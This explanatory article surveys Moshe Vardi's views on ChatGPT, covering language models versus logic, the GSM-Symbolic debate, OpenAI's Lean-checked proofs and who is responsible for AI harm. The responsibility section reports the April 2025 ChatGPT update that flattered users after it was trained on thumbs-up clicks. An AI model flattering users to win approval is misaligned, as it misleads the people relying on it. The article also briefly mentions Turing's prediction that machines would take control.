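# Moshe Vardi on ChatGPT and large language models

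## Who Moshe Vardi is and how he judged ChatGPT

Moshe Y. Vardi is an Israeli computer scientist and logician at Rice University in Houston. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, he has commented on it and its underlying technology in magazine columns, lectures and interviews. His field is automated reasoning, which builds programs that draw conclusions by explicit rules of logic. Much of his work supports verification, which means checking that a chip or program does what its designers intended. He and Pierre Wolper shared the 2000 Gödel Prize for a method that turns a requirement such as "every request eventually gets an answer" into an abstract machine, then searches for any run of the system that would break the requirement. In its biography, *Moshe Y. Vardi*, Academia Europaea credits him with more than 750 papers and lists him as a member of the US National Academy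 of Sciences and the National Academy of Engineering.

From 2008 to 2017 he also ran *Communications of the ACM* (CACM), the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing. He remains a senior editor there and writes the column "Vardi's Insights".

His worry about AI predates ChatGPT and began in 2011, when IBM's question-answering system Watson beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but people had expected that for years. Watson was a surprise, he told Barbara Steffen in the interview *Let's Talk AI with Moshe Y. Vardi*, and it made him think that AI might be closer than people supposed. The more he thought about the consequences, the less he liked them, and he describes himself as something of a Cassandra over the following decade. In 2015 he asked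 in a column whether information technology was destroying the middle class. After one of his talks on automation and jobs, a listener told him to stop giving such talks because they would be bad for funding.

### What a large language model does

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The larger models have many billions of parameters.

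Engineers first split the training text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network takes a stretch of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "the cat sat on the", it might give "mat" a probability of 0.3, "floor" 0.2 and "parliament" almost 0. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually comes next in the text. If that token is "mat", the penalty is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. If the network had given "mat" a probability of 0.9, the penalty would have been about 0.1. The training program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous body of text.

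To write, the trained model picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and computes the probabilities again. At this stage it only continues the text it receives, so it may well follow a question with more questions. OpenAI therefore trained it further on sample dialogues and people's ratings of its replies, so that the most likely continuation of a question became an answer. The basic training penalty measures how well the network predicted what somebody wrote, so it favors true statements only to the extent that people tend to write them.

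### Sooner than he expected

Vardi starts by acknowledging that ChatGPT works. He told Steffen that it produces text at a human level, and that two years earlier he would not have guessed this would happen so soon. Very few people predicted it. Vardi had already come to believe a decade before, because of Watson, that AI was nearer than it looked, but his revised estimate was still too cautious.

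Vardi says that people "simply scaled up some models" and at a certain point human-like text came out. Taken literally, this explanation is incomplete. In the slides of his 2023 lecture *Artificial Intelligence Past and Present*, he attributes the success of deep learning (neural networks with many layers) to better training algorithms and architectures, as well as faster hardware and larger datasets. His timeline of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content on request, begins with the transformer, a new network design from 2017, and continues with OpenAI's GPT in 2018 and GPT-2 in 2019. GPT-2 could already write passable paragraphs. The change seemed sudden partly because most people first saw such text in ChatGPT, while specialists had watched it improve for three years.

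But the specialists did not have a forecast either. OpenAI researchers reported in 2020 that the prediction penalty falls along a smooth curve as parameters, data and computing power grow. Researchers can use such a curve to estimate roughly what penalty a model ten times larger will reach, but not the penalty at which the output begins to pass for a person's. Vardi's remark that we do not fully understand how this happened seems right in this sense. Engineers know the training procedure exactly, since they wrote it, but they cannot explain why reducing one number should produce so many different abilities.

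By 2024, Vardi viewed ChatGPT in light of AI's history. For decades the field had promised more than it delivered, and command of language had been its most sought-after goal. Now machines could converse fluently. He recognized that this fluency did not make them reliable, since their sentences are polished even when they are nonsense. He still thought the change made artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, seem much closer.

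Vardi has been careful not to turn that statement about distance into a date. When Steffen asked him to place the future of AI on a scale from 1, for systems like ChatGPT, to 10, for general systems that surpass people, he gave no number. He answered that the direction of technology is extremely difficult to predict and that scientists see only a little further than others. His own prediction about the COVID-19 vaccine was wrong. When the pandemic began, he told people to expect a vaccine in five years, and it took one. In November 2025, *Communications of the ACM* introduced one of his columns with a line that still described AGI as a "dream" that Silicon Valley was spending tens of billions of dollars to chase.

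### The brain as an existence proof

Some people suggested to Vardi that a model with ten trillion parameters will be as intelligent as a human being. That is nearly sixty times the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and which his slides describe as the model behind ChatGPT. Vardi is sceptical. We do not understand AGI, or even human intelligence, well enough to say when we will reach it. Nobody has a theory connecting a model's size to its intelligence, which we would need to set a threshold in parameters.

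A more mundane reason to side with him is that parameter count is a poor measure even of how good a language model is. In 2022 the AI company DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on far more text than usual for that size, and it outperformed DeepMind's own Gopher, which had 280 billion. If a model a quarter as large can do better, no single number of parameters can be the threshold for human-level intelligence.

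None of this makes him doubt that machines can reach human-level intelligence. "I'm a materialist," he told Steffen. He argues that the brain is a biological machine with a great many neurons, which evolution has had billions of years to refine. Since the brain has human-level intelligence, such intelligence can exist in a physical object, even a fairly small one. Vardi therefore "wouldn't bet against" people achieving the same with non-biological technology.

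The argument depends most on its last step, from brains to other materials. A critic can grant that the brain is a physical machine and still hold that its abilities depend on its particular chemistry. The philosopher John Searle made a similar argument about the mind. A computer simulation of digestion digests nothing, and on his view a simulation of thinking need not think. Vardi does not address that objection, but elsewhere in the interview he offers a relevant analogy. Early inventors tried to fly by flapping wings, as birds do, but fixed wings and an engine were what worked. A different mechanism will do if intelligence is like flight, which we recognise by what it accomplishes, but may not if it is like digestion. Flight seems the better comparison for AGI, which is defined by the ability to perform tasks. Searle's point has more force against the claim that such a machine would be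 conscious, which Vardi does not make.

Evolution took a very long time to produce wings, but engineers who set out to build them needed far less. So the long time evolution took to produce intelligence doesn't necessarily mean that intelligence is hard to achieve, or count against Vardi's view.

If the argument works, it shows that some arrangement of non-living matter could be as intelligent as a person. It doesn't show that a network trained to predict text is such an arrangement, or a step towards one, so someone could accept every premise and still think that LLMs are a dead end. Vardi's own research tries to join neural networks to explicit logic, which suggests that he expects something to be missing from LLMs. The argument also doesn't establish how a machine as intelligent as a person would behave. Vardi says we don't know whether it would wait for instructions or develop motivations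 of its own, and this is one of his reasons for wanting the industry to slow down.

### Leibniz's aim and Turing's

Vardi ends the 2023 lecture by asking what such machines are for, if they are possible. He opens the lecture with a riddle. If a lily doubles in size every day and covers a pond after 30 days, when did it cover half? The answer is day 29. He presumably puts the riddle before a history of AI because anything that grows by doubling looks modest until shortly before it is everywhere.

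AI has repeatedly fallen short of expectations. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt built a single-layer neural network that could recognise images, and *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the machine to one day walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious. Single-layer networks turned out to have limited power, and the first "AI winter", a period of lost confidence and funding, followed. Japan's Fifth Generation project of 1982, a ten-year plan to build massively parallel computers that ran on logic, did not deliver either. Vardi says that logicians, too, have overpromised.

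Vardi traces the enterprise to Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716), who dreamed of a universal language that could express all knowledge, along with rules of calculation that machines could use to work out what follows from it. Leibniz expected this to strengthen the mind far more than lenses strengthen the eyes. Vardi calls that aim "Intelligence Augmentation" and contrasts it with Alan Turing's. Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" proposed the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Vardi thinks Turing's aim was to create machines that nobody can distinguish from people. He also quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who in 2023 called the use of AI to generate fake people "an immoral act of vandalism" for which companies should be liable.

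The contrast is a little unfair to Turing. He introduced the game to replace the vague question of whether machines can think, not as a plan for a product. But he also hoped, in a line Vardi quotes, that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", and competing with people is a different ambition from equipping them. ChatGPT fits both sides, so the distinction is better for classifying purposes than machines. Its training rewards resemblance to human writing, which is almost exactly Turing's criterion, yet a person who uses it to search a literature too large to read is using it as Leibniz's lens.

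Vardi also complains of what he calls "the Turing Gap". He admires Turing's 1950 paper as a philosophical case that intelligent machines are feasible, but objects that Turing never discusses what they would do to society, and that "could" does not imply "should". He makes the same point in *Considering the Impact of Technology on Society*, an interview in CACM's "Last Byte" series of March 2023, where he applies the AI researcher Stuart Russell's question "What if we succeed?" to AGI. He asks it because of the success of deep learning in general and the damage he thinks social media has done. The interview never mentions ChatGPT.

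Vardi is very nearly right about the paper. Turing does list, among the objections he expects, the thought that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, but he gives it only a few lines. He jokes that it calls for consolation more than refutation, which rather supports Vardi's complaint. The complaint goes too far when applied to Turing himself, because he had foreseen at least one consequence. He said in a 1951 talk that once machine thinking had started, we would have to expect the machines to take control at some stage, though he did not propose to do anything about it.

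### His texts from 2023 to 2026

Vardi's writing since ChatGPT's release falls into two groups, and only the first discusses language models or generative AI at any length.

- 2023: the lecture *Artificial Intelligence Past and Present*.
- Autumn 2023, with later edits: the interview with Steffen. He places ChatGPT "about a year ago", but the printed text also calls the psychologist Daniel Kahneman "recently departed", and Kahneman died in March 2024. The publication index rankdblp, under *Moshe Y. Vardi*, lists it as a book chapter of 2026.
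- 2024: *Is Computing a Discipline in Crisis?*, a CACM column that asks a professional society to convene a conversation about the future of AI.
- 2025: *Will AI Destroy the World Wide Web?*, a column on the threat that generative AI poses to the Web's business model.
- July 2026: *Whither Computing?*, a column on what coding agents are doing to the profession. AI has by now swallowed computing, he writes, and "AI means LLMs".
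- October 2026: an interview in Hebrew about AI and society, by Avi Blizovsky (2026), in *עתיד הבינה המלאכותית* ("The Future of Artificial Intelligence").

The second group of texts is about technology and the computing profession more broadly. Their arguments often apply to language models, but they are not reactions to ChatGPT.

- March 2023: the "Last Byte" interview.
- 2023: the columns *Who Is Responsible Around Here?* and, in May, *ACM for the Public Good*.
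- January 2024: *Computing, You Have Blood on Your Hands!*
- January and March 2025: *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis* and *Homo Ratiocinator*, which the bibliography dblp, under *Moshe Y. Vardi*, dates. The March column looks back over 40,000 years of tools for computing and reasoning.
- November 2025: *Computing Is Indeed a Discipline in Crisis*, on industry's dominance of research and the shrinking of federal funds.
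- January 2026: *Techno-Optimism, Techno-Pessimism, and Techno-Realism*.

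## Language models compared with logical reasoning

Vardi made his fullest comparison of language models with logic in Vienna on 29 November 2024, at a workshop on the future of computer science. The programme from Vienna's Institute for Human Sciences (IWM), *A Paradigm Shift in Computer Science?*, describes a move from logic and algorithmic certainty to probability, with LLMs as "story machines". In his lecture of the same title, Vardi answered that computer science was not undergoing a paradigm shift.

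"Paradigm shift" is the historian Thomas Kuhn's term for scientists replacing the basic concepts of their field, as astronomers did when they put the sun at the centre. In *A Paradigm Shift in Computer Science?*, Vardi accepts that progress in machine learning has been revolutionary. But he argues that learning from data refines methods built on explicit models rather than replacing them, which he calls a "paradigm glide". He points out that people reached the moon using Newton's mechanics, even though later physics had corrected it.

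The analogy is loose because Einstein's equations reduce to Newton's at low speeds, while no similar relation holds between a neural network and a set of logical rules. Learning sometimes replaces earlier methods, as in machine translation, where systems trained on data have almost entirely replaced hand-written grammar rules. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, fits Vardi's thesis better because its designers built physical and biological knowledge into the network. Others in the field still prefer the stronger term "paradigm shift", which the organisers of a March 2026 workshop at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, list among the discipline's fundamental challenges.

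### Two questions about a stop sign

Vardi borrows a distinction from Daniel Kahneman, who called fast, intuitive thinking System 1 and slow, deliberate thinking System 2. Machine learning does the fast kind, such as answering "Is this a stop sign?", and logic does the slow kind, such as answering "Should you stop at a stop sign?". A driver recognises the sign and then stops because that is the rule, without noticing the switch from one kind of thinking to the other. In Vardi and Steffen's interview, he says that much of the past decade's progress in machine learning has been in System 1, and that the challenge now is to integrate the two.

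Self-driving cars show what Vardi hopes to gain by combining data with reasoning. Americans die in crashes at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles. A company using road data alone would need roughly 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its car kills people at no higher a rate than human drivers do, and a major software change could restart the count. Vardi, citing Amnon Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye, puts the requirement at a billion miles for data alone and a million for data combined with reasoning. Engineers can prove, for example, that a car that keeps a certain distance can always brake in time. They then need data only for what they can't prove, such as how accurately the sensors measure that distance.

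The stop-sign example works less well for language models than for image recognition. Vardi puts language in System 2, alongside abstract reasoning. But ChatGPT learned language from data, and in 2024 it could already tell people to stop at a stop sign and explain why. Learned models and logical reasoning can now both answer whether to stop, but they differ in the guarantee that comes with the answer.

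### How a SAT solver works

Vardi's example of a logical method is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. The problem is to find true/false values that make a logical formula true, or to show that none exist. His formula has four variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

(¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ x₄) ∧ (x₃ ∨ x₁ ∨ x₄)

Here ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". Each bracket is a clause and must contain at least one true item. Vardi's solution is x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 1. The first clause holds because x₁ is 0, which makes ¬x₁ true. The second holds because x₂ is 0, and the third because x₃ is 1.

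A person could try all 16 combinations, of which 10 work. With a million variables, the number of combinations would be about 300,000 digits long, and Vardi says current solvers can handle millions of variables.

Solvers manage this by skipping nearly all the combinations. The basic method, which Martin Davis, George Logemann and Donald Loveland published in 1962, guesses a value for one variable and works out what follows. Say the solver guesses x₁ = 1 and then x₂ = 0. Only x₃ can now make the first clause true, so the solver sets x₃ to 1 without guessing. All three clauses then hold whatever x₄ is. When the values chosen so far make a clause false, the solver backtracks and tries another value.

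Since the 1990s, solvers have also learned from these dead ends. If the example had a fourth clause, (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃), a solver might guess x₁ = 1, then x₄ = 1, then x₂ = 0. The first clause would then force x₃ to be 1, and the fourth would force it to be 0. Tracing this conflict back, the solver finds that x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 together caused it and that x₄ played no part. It adds a clause that forbids this pair of values, (¬x₁ ∨ x₂), and undoes its guesses for x₂ and x₄. Since x₁ is still 1, the new clause immediately forces x₂ to be 1. The clause excludes a quarter of all combinations, however many variables the formula has.

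The solver's answers can be checked without trusting the solver. If it reports a solution, one pass through the clauses is enough to check it. If it reports that there is none, it can print its learned clauses in order, and a much simpler program can confirm that each one follows from those before it and that the last is a contradiction.

But solvers have limits. SAT is NP-complete, so a method guaranteed to be fast on every formula would give fast methods for thousands of other hard problems, and nobody has found one. Solvers do well on formulas from chip and software design because those have a lot of structure. A standard solver can fail on a fairly small formula stating that 20 pigeons fit into 19 holes, one to a hole. Somebody also has to write the formula, and no one can write "this picture shows a stop sign" as a clause. *Symbolic Reasoning in the Age of Large Language Models* (Van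 den Broeck, 2025) describes symbolic methods as correct on all problems but limited in scope and often intractable, and transformers as correct on many problems, tractable and unlimited in scope.

### The Apple study

Vardi's case for logic is strong, but his evidence against language models is weaker. His main evidence is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study by Apple researchers from the previous month. The researchers turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, into templates with slots for names and numbers. They filled each template 50 times to make 5,000 questions, and tested 25 models. The new numbers help show whether a model understands a problem or has memorised the published version.

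They also made a version with an irrelevant remark in each question. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 questions (% correct) | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant remark |
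|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

On his slide, Vardi quotes one of the researchers, Mehrdad Farajtabar, who said that they "found no evidence of formal reasoning in language models" and that changing names could alter results by 10%. The paper presents the lack of genuine reasoning only as a hypothesis, and it reports that changing names affects results less than changing numbers does.

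The statisticians Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov soon challenged these results in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a reanalysis published in ICLR Blogposts. Taking each model separately, they found that only 3 of the 25 did significantly worse on the new questions, and one did better. Across all the models together, they found weak evidence of a drop. They also argued that chance would produce the variation in scores between versions that Mirzadeh and colleagues had found striking. A model that gets 80% of questions right on average will usually score between 72 and 88 on a set of 100.

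The new questions also used larger numbers, which made the arithmetic harder. In the paper's sample template, the child has 62 toys in the original question and between 100 and 500 in the new ones. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the numbers had shifted upward. They retested 20 open models and found a significant drop in accuracy in eight, but accounting for the larger numbers removed the drop in four of them. For two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, they could find no explanation except patterns learned from training data, so Farajtabar's description does seem to fit some models. They tested no model above 30 billion parameters, though, so their results are weak evidence about the best models of 2024 and even weaker evidence about those of 2026.

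Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of the paper. They concede that the drops are not significant on their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a system that truly understood a question would answer it correctly every time, whatever name the child in it had, so they consider the variation in scores a finding in itself. They have a point about what "formal" means, since renaming the variables in a formula may change how long a SAT solver takes but never changes the correct answer. But people also fail this standard when they slip on a sum they know how to do. Hardly anyone had claimed that a language model is a SAT solver, and failing the standard shows only that it isn't one.

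The questions with irrelevant remarks are better evidence. Ivanova and her co-authors agree that every model did significantly worse on them. The kiwi mistake is understandable, since a reader might suppose that the small kiwis were mentioned because they didn't count. In March 2026, GPT-4o and two newer Claude models again lost many points on new questions of this kind, but no more than about two points on those whose extra remark clearly changed nothing. That result is suggestive but not conclusive, because a language model selected those questions and kept only 117 of 945. Some of the 2024 mistakes also can't be explained this way. One question gave the current prices of some school supplies, asked what Liam should pay now, and mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

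### Subtracting 5 from 35

The other example is Vardi's own exchange with o1-preview, a model OpenAI had released that September and trained to reason at length before answering. He asked how many times in his life he could subtract 5 from 35. The model's answer was only once, because afterwards the number is 30, not 35.

This is the stock answer to an old riddle, usually told with the number 25. The words "in my life" spoil the riddle because they make the question about how often a person can do a sum, and a person can repeat the same sum every day. The wording was probably so close to the riddle's that the riddle's answer became the most probable continuation. People make similar mistakes. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take into the ark?", most say two, although the ark was Noah's, and Kahneman uses this as an example of System 1. Vardi's example is therefore a good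 illustration of a system built for slow answers giving a fast one.

But a single exchange can only show that this sometimes happens. o1-preview's answers to the same prompt varied from run to run, and Vardi reports only one. The exchange also doesn't show whether the model failed to reason or treated the question as a joke, as many people would at a party. Vardi would have learned much more from fifty rewordings, each run several times, along with a plain control question such as "Can I subtract 5 from 35 again tomorrow?"

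### Scaling since the lecture

Vardi also suggested that the models were running out of room to improve. Under the heading "The End of Scaling Age" he cited OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that gains from scaling up pre-training (the basic next-token training) had levelled off. Earlier that month Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were seeing less progress despite higher costs.

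Language models have kept improving since Vardi spoke, as measured by the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research group Epoch AI makes by combining many benchmarks.

Sutskever could still be right, because he was talking about pre-training and the index does not show where a gain came from. He also said that "scaling the right thing" mattered more than ever. Much of the later improvement came from a different kind of training, in which a model works through a problem at length and earns a reward if a program can confirm the result, such as a correct sum or code that passes its tests. o1-preview was an early product of this method. The reports Vardi cited described one way of improving the models fairly well, but they were a poor guide to how good the models would get.

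### Theorems from language models

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved results that bear directly on the claim about formal reasoning. One is Christopher Sogge's 1991 local smoothing conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that a wave can focus very sharply only for a short time, so the focusing is much milder at a typical moment than at the worst one. Mathematicians had settled the two-dimensional case in 2019, and OpenAI's proof covers every dimension. InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) ("Cracked a 1991 conjecture") notes that the proof also settles two other well-known problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. The model found the proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean was ready the next day.

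Lean is a proof assistant, software that checks proofs mechanically. Its small core program accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from theorems it has already checked, so fluent writing can't make up for an invalid step.

The other result concerns SAT itself. For formulas with three items per clause, like Vardi's, the best known method needed about 1.307ⁿ steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. Under the exponential time hypothesis, no method can push that base below some fixed number greater than 1. Hundreds of papers had used this as a premise. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* ("OpenAI announces three major scientific breakthroughs"), reports that OpenAI's system proved the hypothesis false, with the proof checked in Lean. The base can therefore be made as close to 1 as desired. A language model has thus settled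 a question about the limits of Vardi's own tools, although today's solvers are no faster because turning the theorem into practical algorithms will take much more work.

These proofs refute the general claim that language models do no formal reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as taking logical steps towards a novel goal, and they stress novelty because it rules out memorised solutions. Proving an open conjecture clearly meets that definition. According to OpenAI, the model that disproved a conjecture about distances in the plane in May 2026 was a general-purpose reasoning model, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor set up to search through proof strategies. This is evidence against the objection that a hidden symbolic program produced the result. If all this is still called very abstract pattern matching, the phrase no longer describes an alternative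 to reasoning. Farajtabar's remark may have been a fair report on the models of 2024, but it was a poor basis for a conclusion about what language models can do.

Vardi's own thesis, that learning needs logic, holds up better. On 6 October OpenAI released manuscripts on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count complete Lean certificates for 42% of them and report that within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists the results on logic and theoretical computer science and repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the results without a Lean version could have issues. Without a certificate, readers must find the mistakes in a long, confidently written argument themselves.

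noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that Lean guarantees a proof of the formal statement, but a person has to judge whether that statement matches the conjecture in the title. If the translation is wrong, Lean reports no error, and the result is a true theorem about something else.

The partnership also divides the work in a way its advocates did not expect. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long called for hybrids of neural networks and explicit logic, known as neurosymbolic AI. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he would have the networks recognise patterns while classical techniques help with planning and reasoning. In OpenAI's work, however, the language model planned the arguments and logic mainly checked them. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model generated the arguments,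 while staff helped write up and formalise the proofs. This fits "refines but does not replace" quite well but conflicts somewhat with Vardi's assignment of all slow thinking to logic.

Vardi's own research in this area started before ChatGPT. In a 2019 paper, he and four colleagues trained a neural network on the travelling salesman problem, which asks whether some route through a set of cities is shorter than a given limit. They trained it on pairs of nearly identical questions, with the limit set 2% above the length of the shortest route in one and 2% below it in the other. The network got about 80% right, which is impressive for such close calls. But unlike a SAT solver, which returns a solution with each "yes", the network gives no route to check.

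### Explanation and justification

In Vardi and Steffen's interview, Vardi says, "I do not need explanations. I need justifications." He credits the idea to a talk he had heard that morning. An explanation describes how a system arrived at a recommendation, while a justification gives a reason to accept it. If a bank's program refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, an accurate explanation may show that the refusal was unjustified.

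A Lean proof can be the opposite case, a justification without much explanation. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen, who works on quantum computing, complains that OpenAI's write-up of a proof in his field spends pages on routine setup and then introduces its key idea in passing. He grants that there is a Lean proof but says it "doesn't give me any understanding." That may not matter to someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to use the idea elsewhere needs the explanation too. Vardi seems to want both. A year after the interview, he called explainable AI "a must" and argued that explanations should be high-level, which for him means logical. Such an explanation would often serve as a justification as well.

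Most requests to language models involve no formal statement to prove, so the answers still lack justification. Leslie Valiant, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, makes almost the same complaint as Vardi in *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (2026). He argues that machine learning gives us principled grounds to trust a model's smooth prose but no comparable grounds to trust its content. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) presents Logitext, a system that tries to narrow this gap for documents that are only partly logical. For example, a rule might grant a refund if the goods are faulty and the complaint is reasonable. A solver can handle the "if" and the "and", but a language model has to judge what counts as reasonable, so the conclusion is only as reliable as that judgement.

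## Who is responsible for the harm

Within months of ChatGPT's release, Vardi asked who should answer for a language model's mistakes. His March 2023 column in *Communications of the ACM*, "Who Is Responsible Around Here?", discusses ChatGPT together with two policy documents from October 2022: the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and an ACM statement on algorithmic systems.

The Blueprint sets out five principles. Automated systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate and should protect people's data. People should know when such a system is making a decision about them and why, and they should be able to turn to a human being instead. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who worked on the document, says in Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* that the goal was to set out "guardrails and protections" for people living with these systems.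 A Communications of the ACM blog post compares the Blueprint to a 1973 US report that set out five principles for handling personal records and led to the Privacy Act of 1974. The Blueprint was not binding and did not lead to a similar law.

The ACM statement comes closer to answering the question in Vardi's title. It holds that organisations should be accountable for the decisions of the algorithms they use, even if they can't explain in detail how the algorithms reached them. That matters for language models because nobody can give such an explanation of their outputs.

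### What "responsible AI" leaves out

In his interview with Steffen, Vardi asks who is supposed to be responsible when people talk about "responsible AI": the technology, the people or the industry. He answers in *How To Be An Ethical Technologist* that people build machines and corporations are driven by profit, so "we should expect people to act ethically." Technologists must therefore think about the consequences of a technology before they build it. Society must also regulate, because companies won't put the public good ahead of profit on their own.

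Vardi is right not to hold the machine responsible, though companies have tried to. Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a refund, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that the airline lost because the chatbot was part of its website and so represented the company. The customer used the chatbot shortly before ChatGPT came out, but the reasoning applies equally to language models.

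Character Technologies, whose chatbots play fictional characters, tried a different defence, arguing that a chatbot's output was protected speech. The Prindle Institute (2026) describes this as an attempt to treat the program as if it were responsible for its output, so that it would also have the rights that go with responsibility. The court did not accept the argument.

An article on AIhub traces part of the confusion to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that acts without step-by-step instructions, while philosophers since Kant have used it for someone who chooses their own moral principles. A company that blames a failure on a system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from the people who trained and released it.

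In *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*, a podcast episode from early 2026, Vardi told Shapira that ChatGPT flatters its users because its makers built it that way and could have built it differently. An incident from April 2025 supports him. OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT praise almost anything users wrote, then withdrew it within days. According to the company, staff had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Some testers felt that the new version was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its other measurements looked good. The flattery resulted from human decisions, but no single person decided on it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson calls this kind of situation "the problem of many hands".

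In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and Morgan (2025) distinguish between causing an outcome, having a role that includes preventing it, being legally liable for it and being morally to blame. The users who clicked thumbs-up helped cause the flattery, but it would be silly to blame them. The testers' role was to notice problems, and they did. Moral blame, if there is any, falls mainly on whoever knew about the testers' doubts and released the update anyway. Legal liability would normally fall on the company. Vardi's answer, "technologists", is too general to capture these differences.

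### Duty against profit

Vardi told Shapira that large corporations are already superintelligent beings. He was thinking of a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine built to make paperclips destroys humanity in the process. Vardi says corporations maximise profit instead of paperclips. The analogy is useful because a company can pursue a goal that few of its employees would choose themselves. Unlike the paperclip machine, a company needs its employees' cooperation, and they can object, leave or tell the press.

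*How To Be An Ethical Technologist* includes one case about language models, and in that case objecting did little good. In December 2020, two years before ChatGPT, Google's managers asked Timnit Gebru, co-lead of the company's ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She left in the dispute that followed. Gebru said she was fired, while Google said she resigned. Google later fired her colleague Margaret Mitchell, and an ACM conference on fairness suspended Google's sponsorship. Gebru had done what Vardi asks of technologists, but the industry went on to build much larger models.

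OpenAI's board had more power but did no better. According to Vardi's 2024 slides, the board fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 out of concern that he cared more about growth than safety, and investors forced it to take him back five days later. The board said only that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees, the people Vardi wants to rely on, also pressured the board by signing a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned.

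Vardi used to put less weight on personal ethics. In his January 2019 column, *Are We Having An Ethical Crisis in Computing?*, he dismissed the idea of an ethics crisis and argued that the remedy for a business model people find offensive is law. Six years later, in *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis*, he still wanted laws but now believed the crisis was real. He had grown more anxious about the harm computing does, and he thought Big Tech's employees were not asking themselves hard questions about their work. He answers "It depends" when asking whether it is ethical to work for Big Tech at all.

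That column doesn't discuss language models, and neither does *Computing, You Have Blood on Your Hands!*, from January 2024, which covers hate speech on Twitter, Facebook's part in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar, and the mental health of young people. Vardi reports that the suicide rate among American children aged 10 to 14 nearly tripled between 2007 and 2017, and notes that the iPhone appeared in 2007. He later called smartphones and social media "the only credible explanation", which is too strong. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that existing research did not show that social media changes adolescent health at the population level. Even if Vardi is right about social media, it would still need to be shown that chatbots do similar damage.

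The column's discussion of what Facebook knew is the part that applies best to large language models. In 2021 Frances Haugen released internal documents showing that Facebook knew about some of the harm its products did, including to teenage girls' body image. A company that has measured a harm can't call it unforeseeable, whether its product is a social network or a language model.

Vardi's premises support his 2019 position better than his later emphasis on personal duty. If companies follow profit, a law can change their behaviour by making harm expensive, without requiring their staff to be unusually brave. Personal ethics still matters because regulators need evidence, and often only employees have it. Haugen's documents fit this pattern, as does Vardi's example of Uber, where a whistleblower leaked more than 124,000 files, though only years after the conduct they exposed.

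### Choice and consent

Steffen asked Vardi whether people really have a choice about using ChatGPT if refusing leaves them less productive than their colleagues. "Not really," he answered. He had kept his flip phone for as long as he could, but gave in when even confirming a doctor's appointment could require a smartphone. He thinks ChatGPT hasn't become that necessary yet, and he doesn't use it for writing.

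He then accuses industry of presenting such problems as matters of personal choice in order to avoid regulation. His example is plastic. Companies encourage people to recycle it, although almost nobody can avoid buying it and he doubts that recycling does much good.
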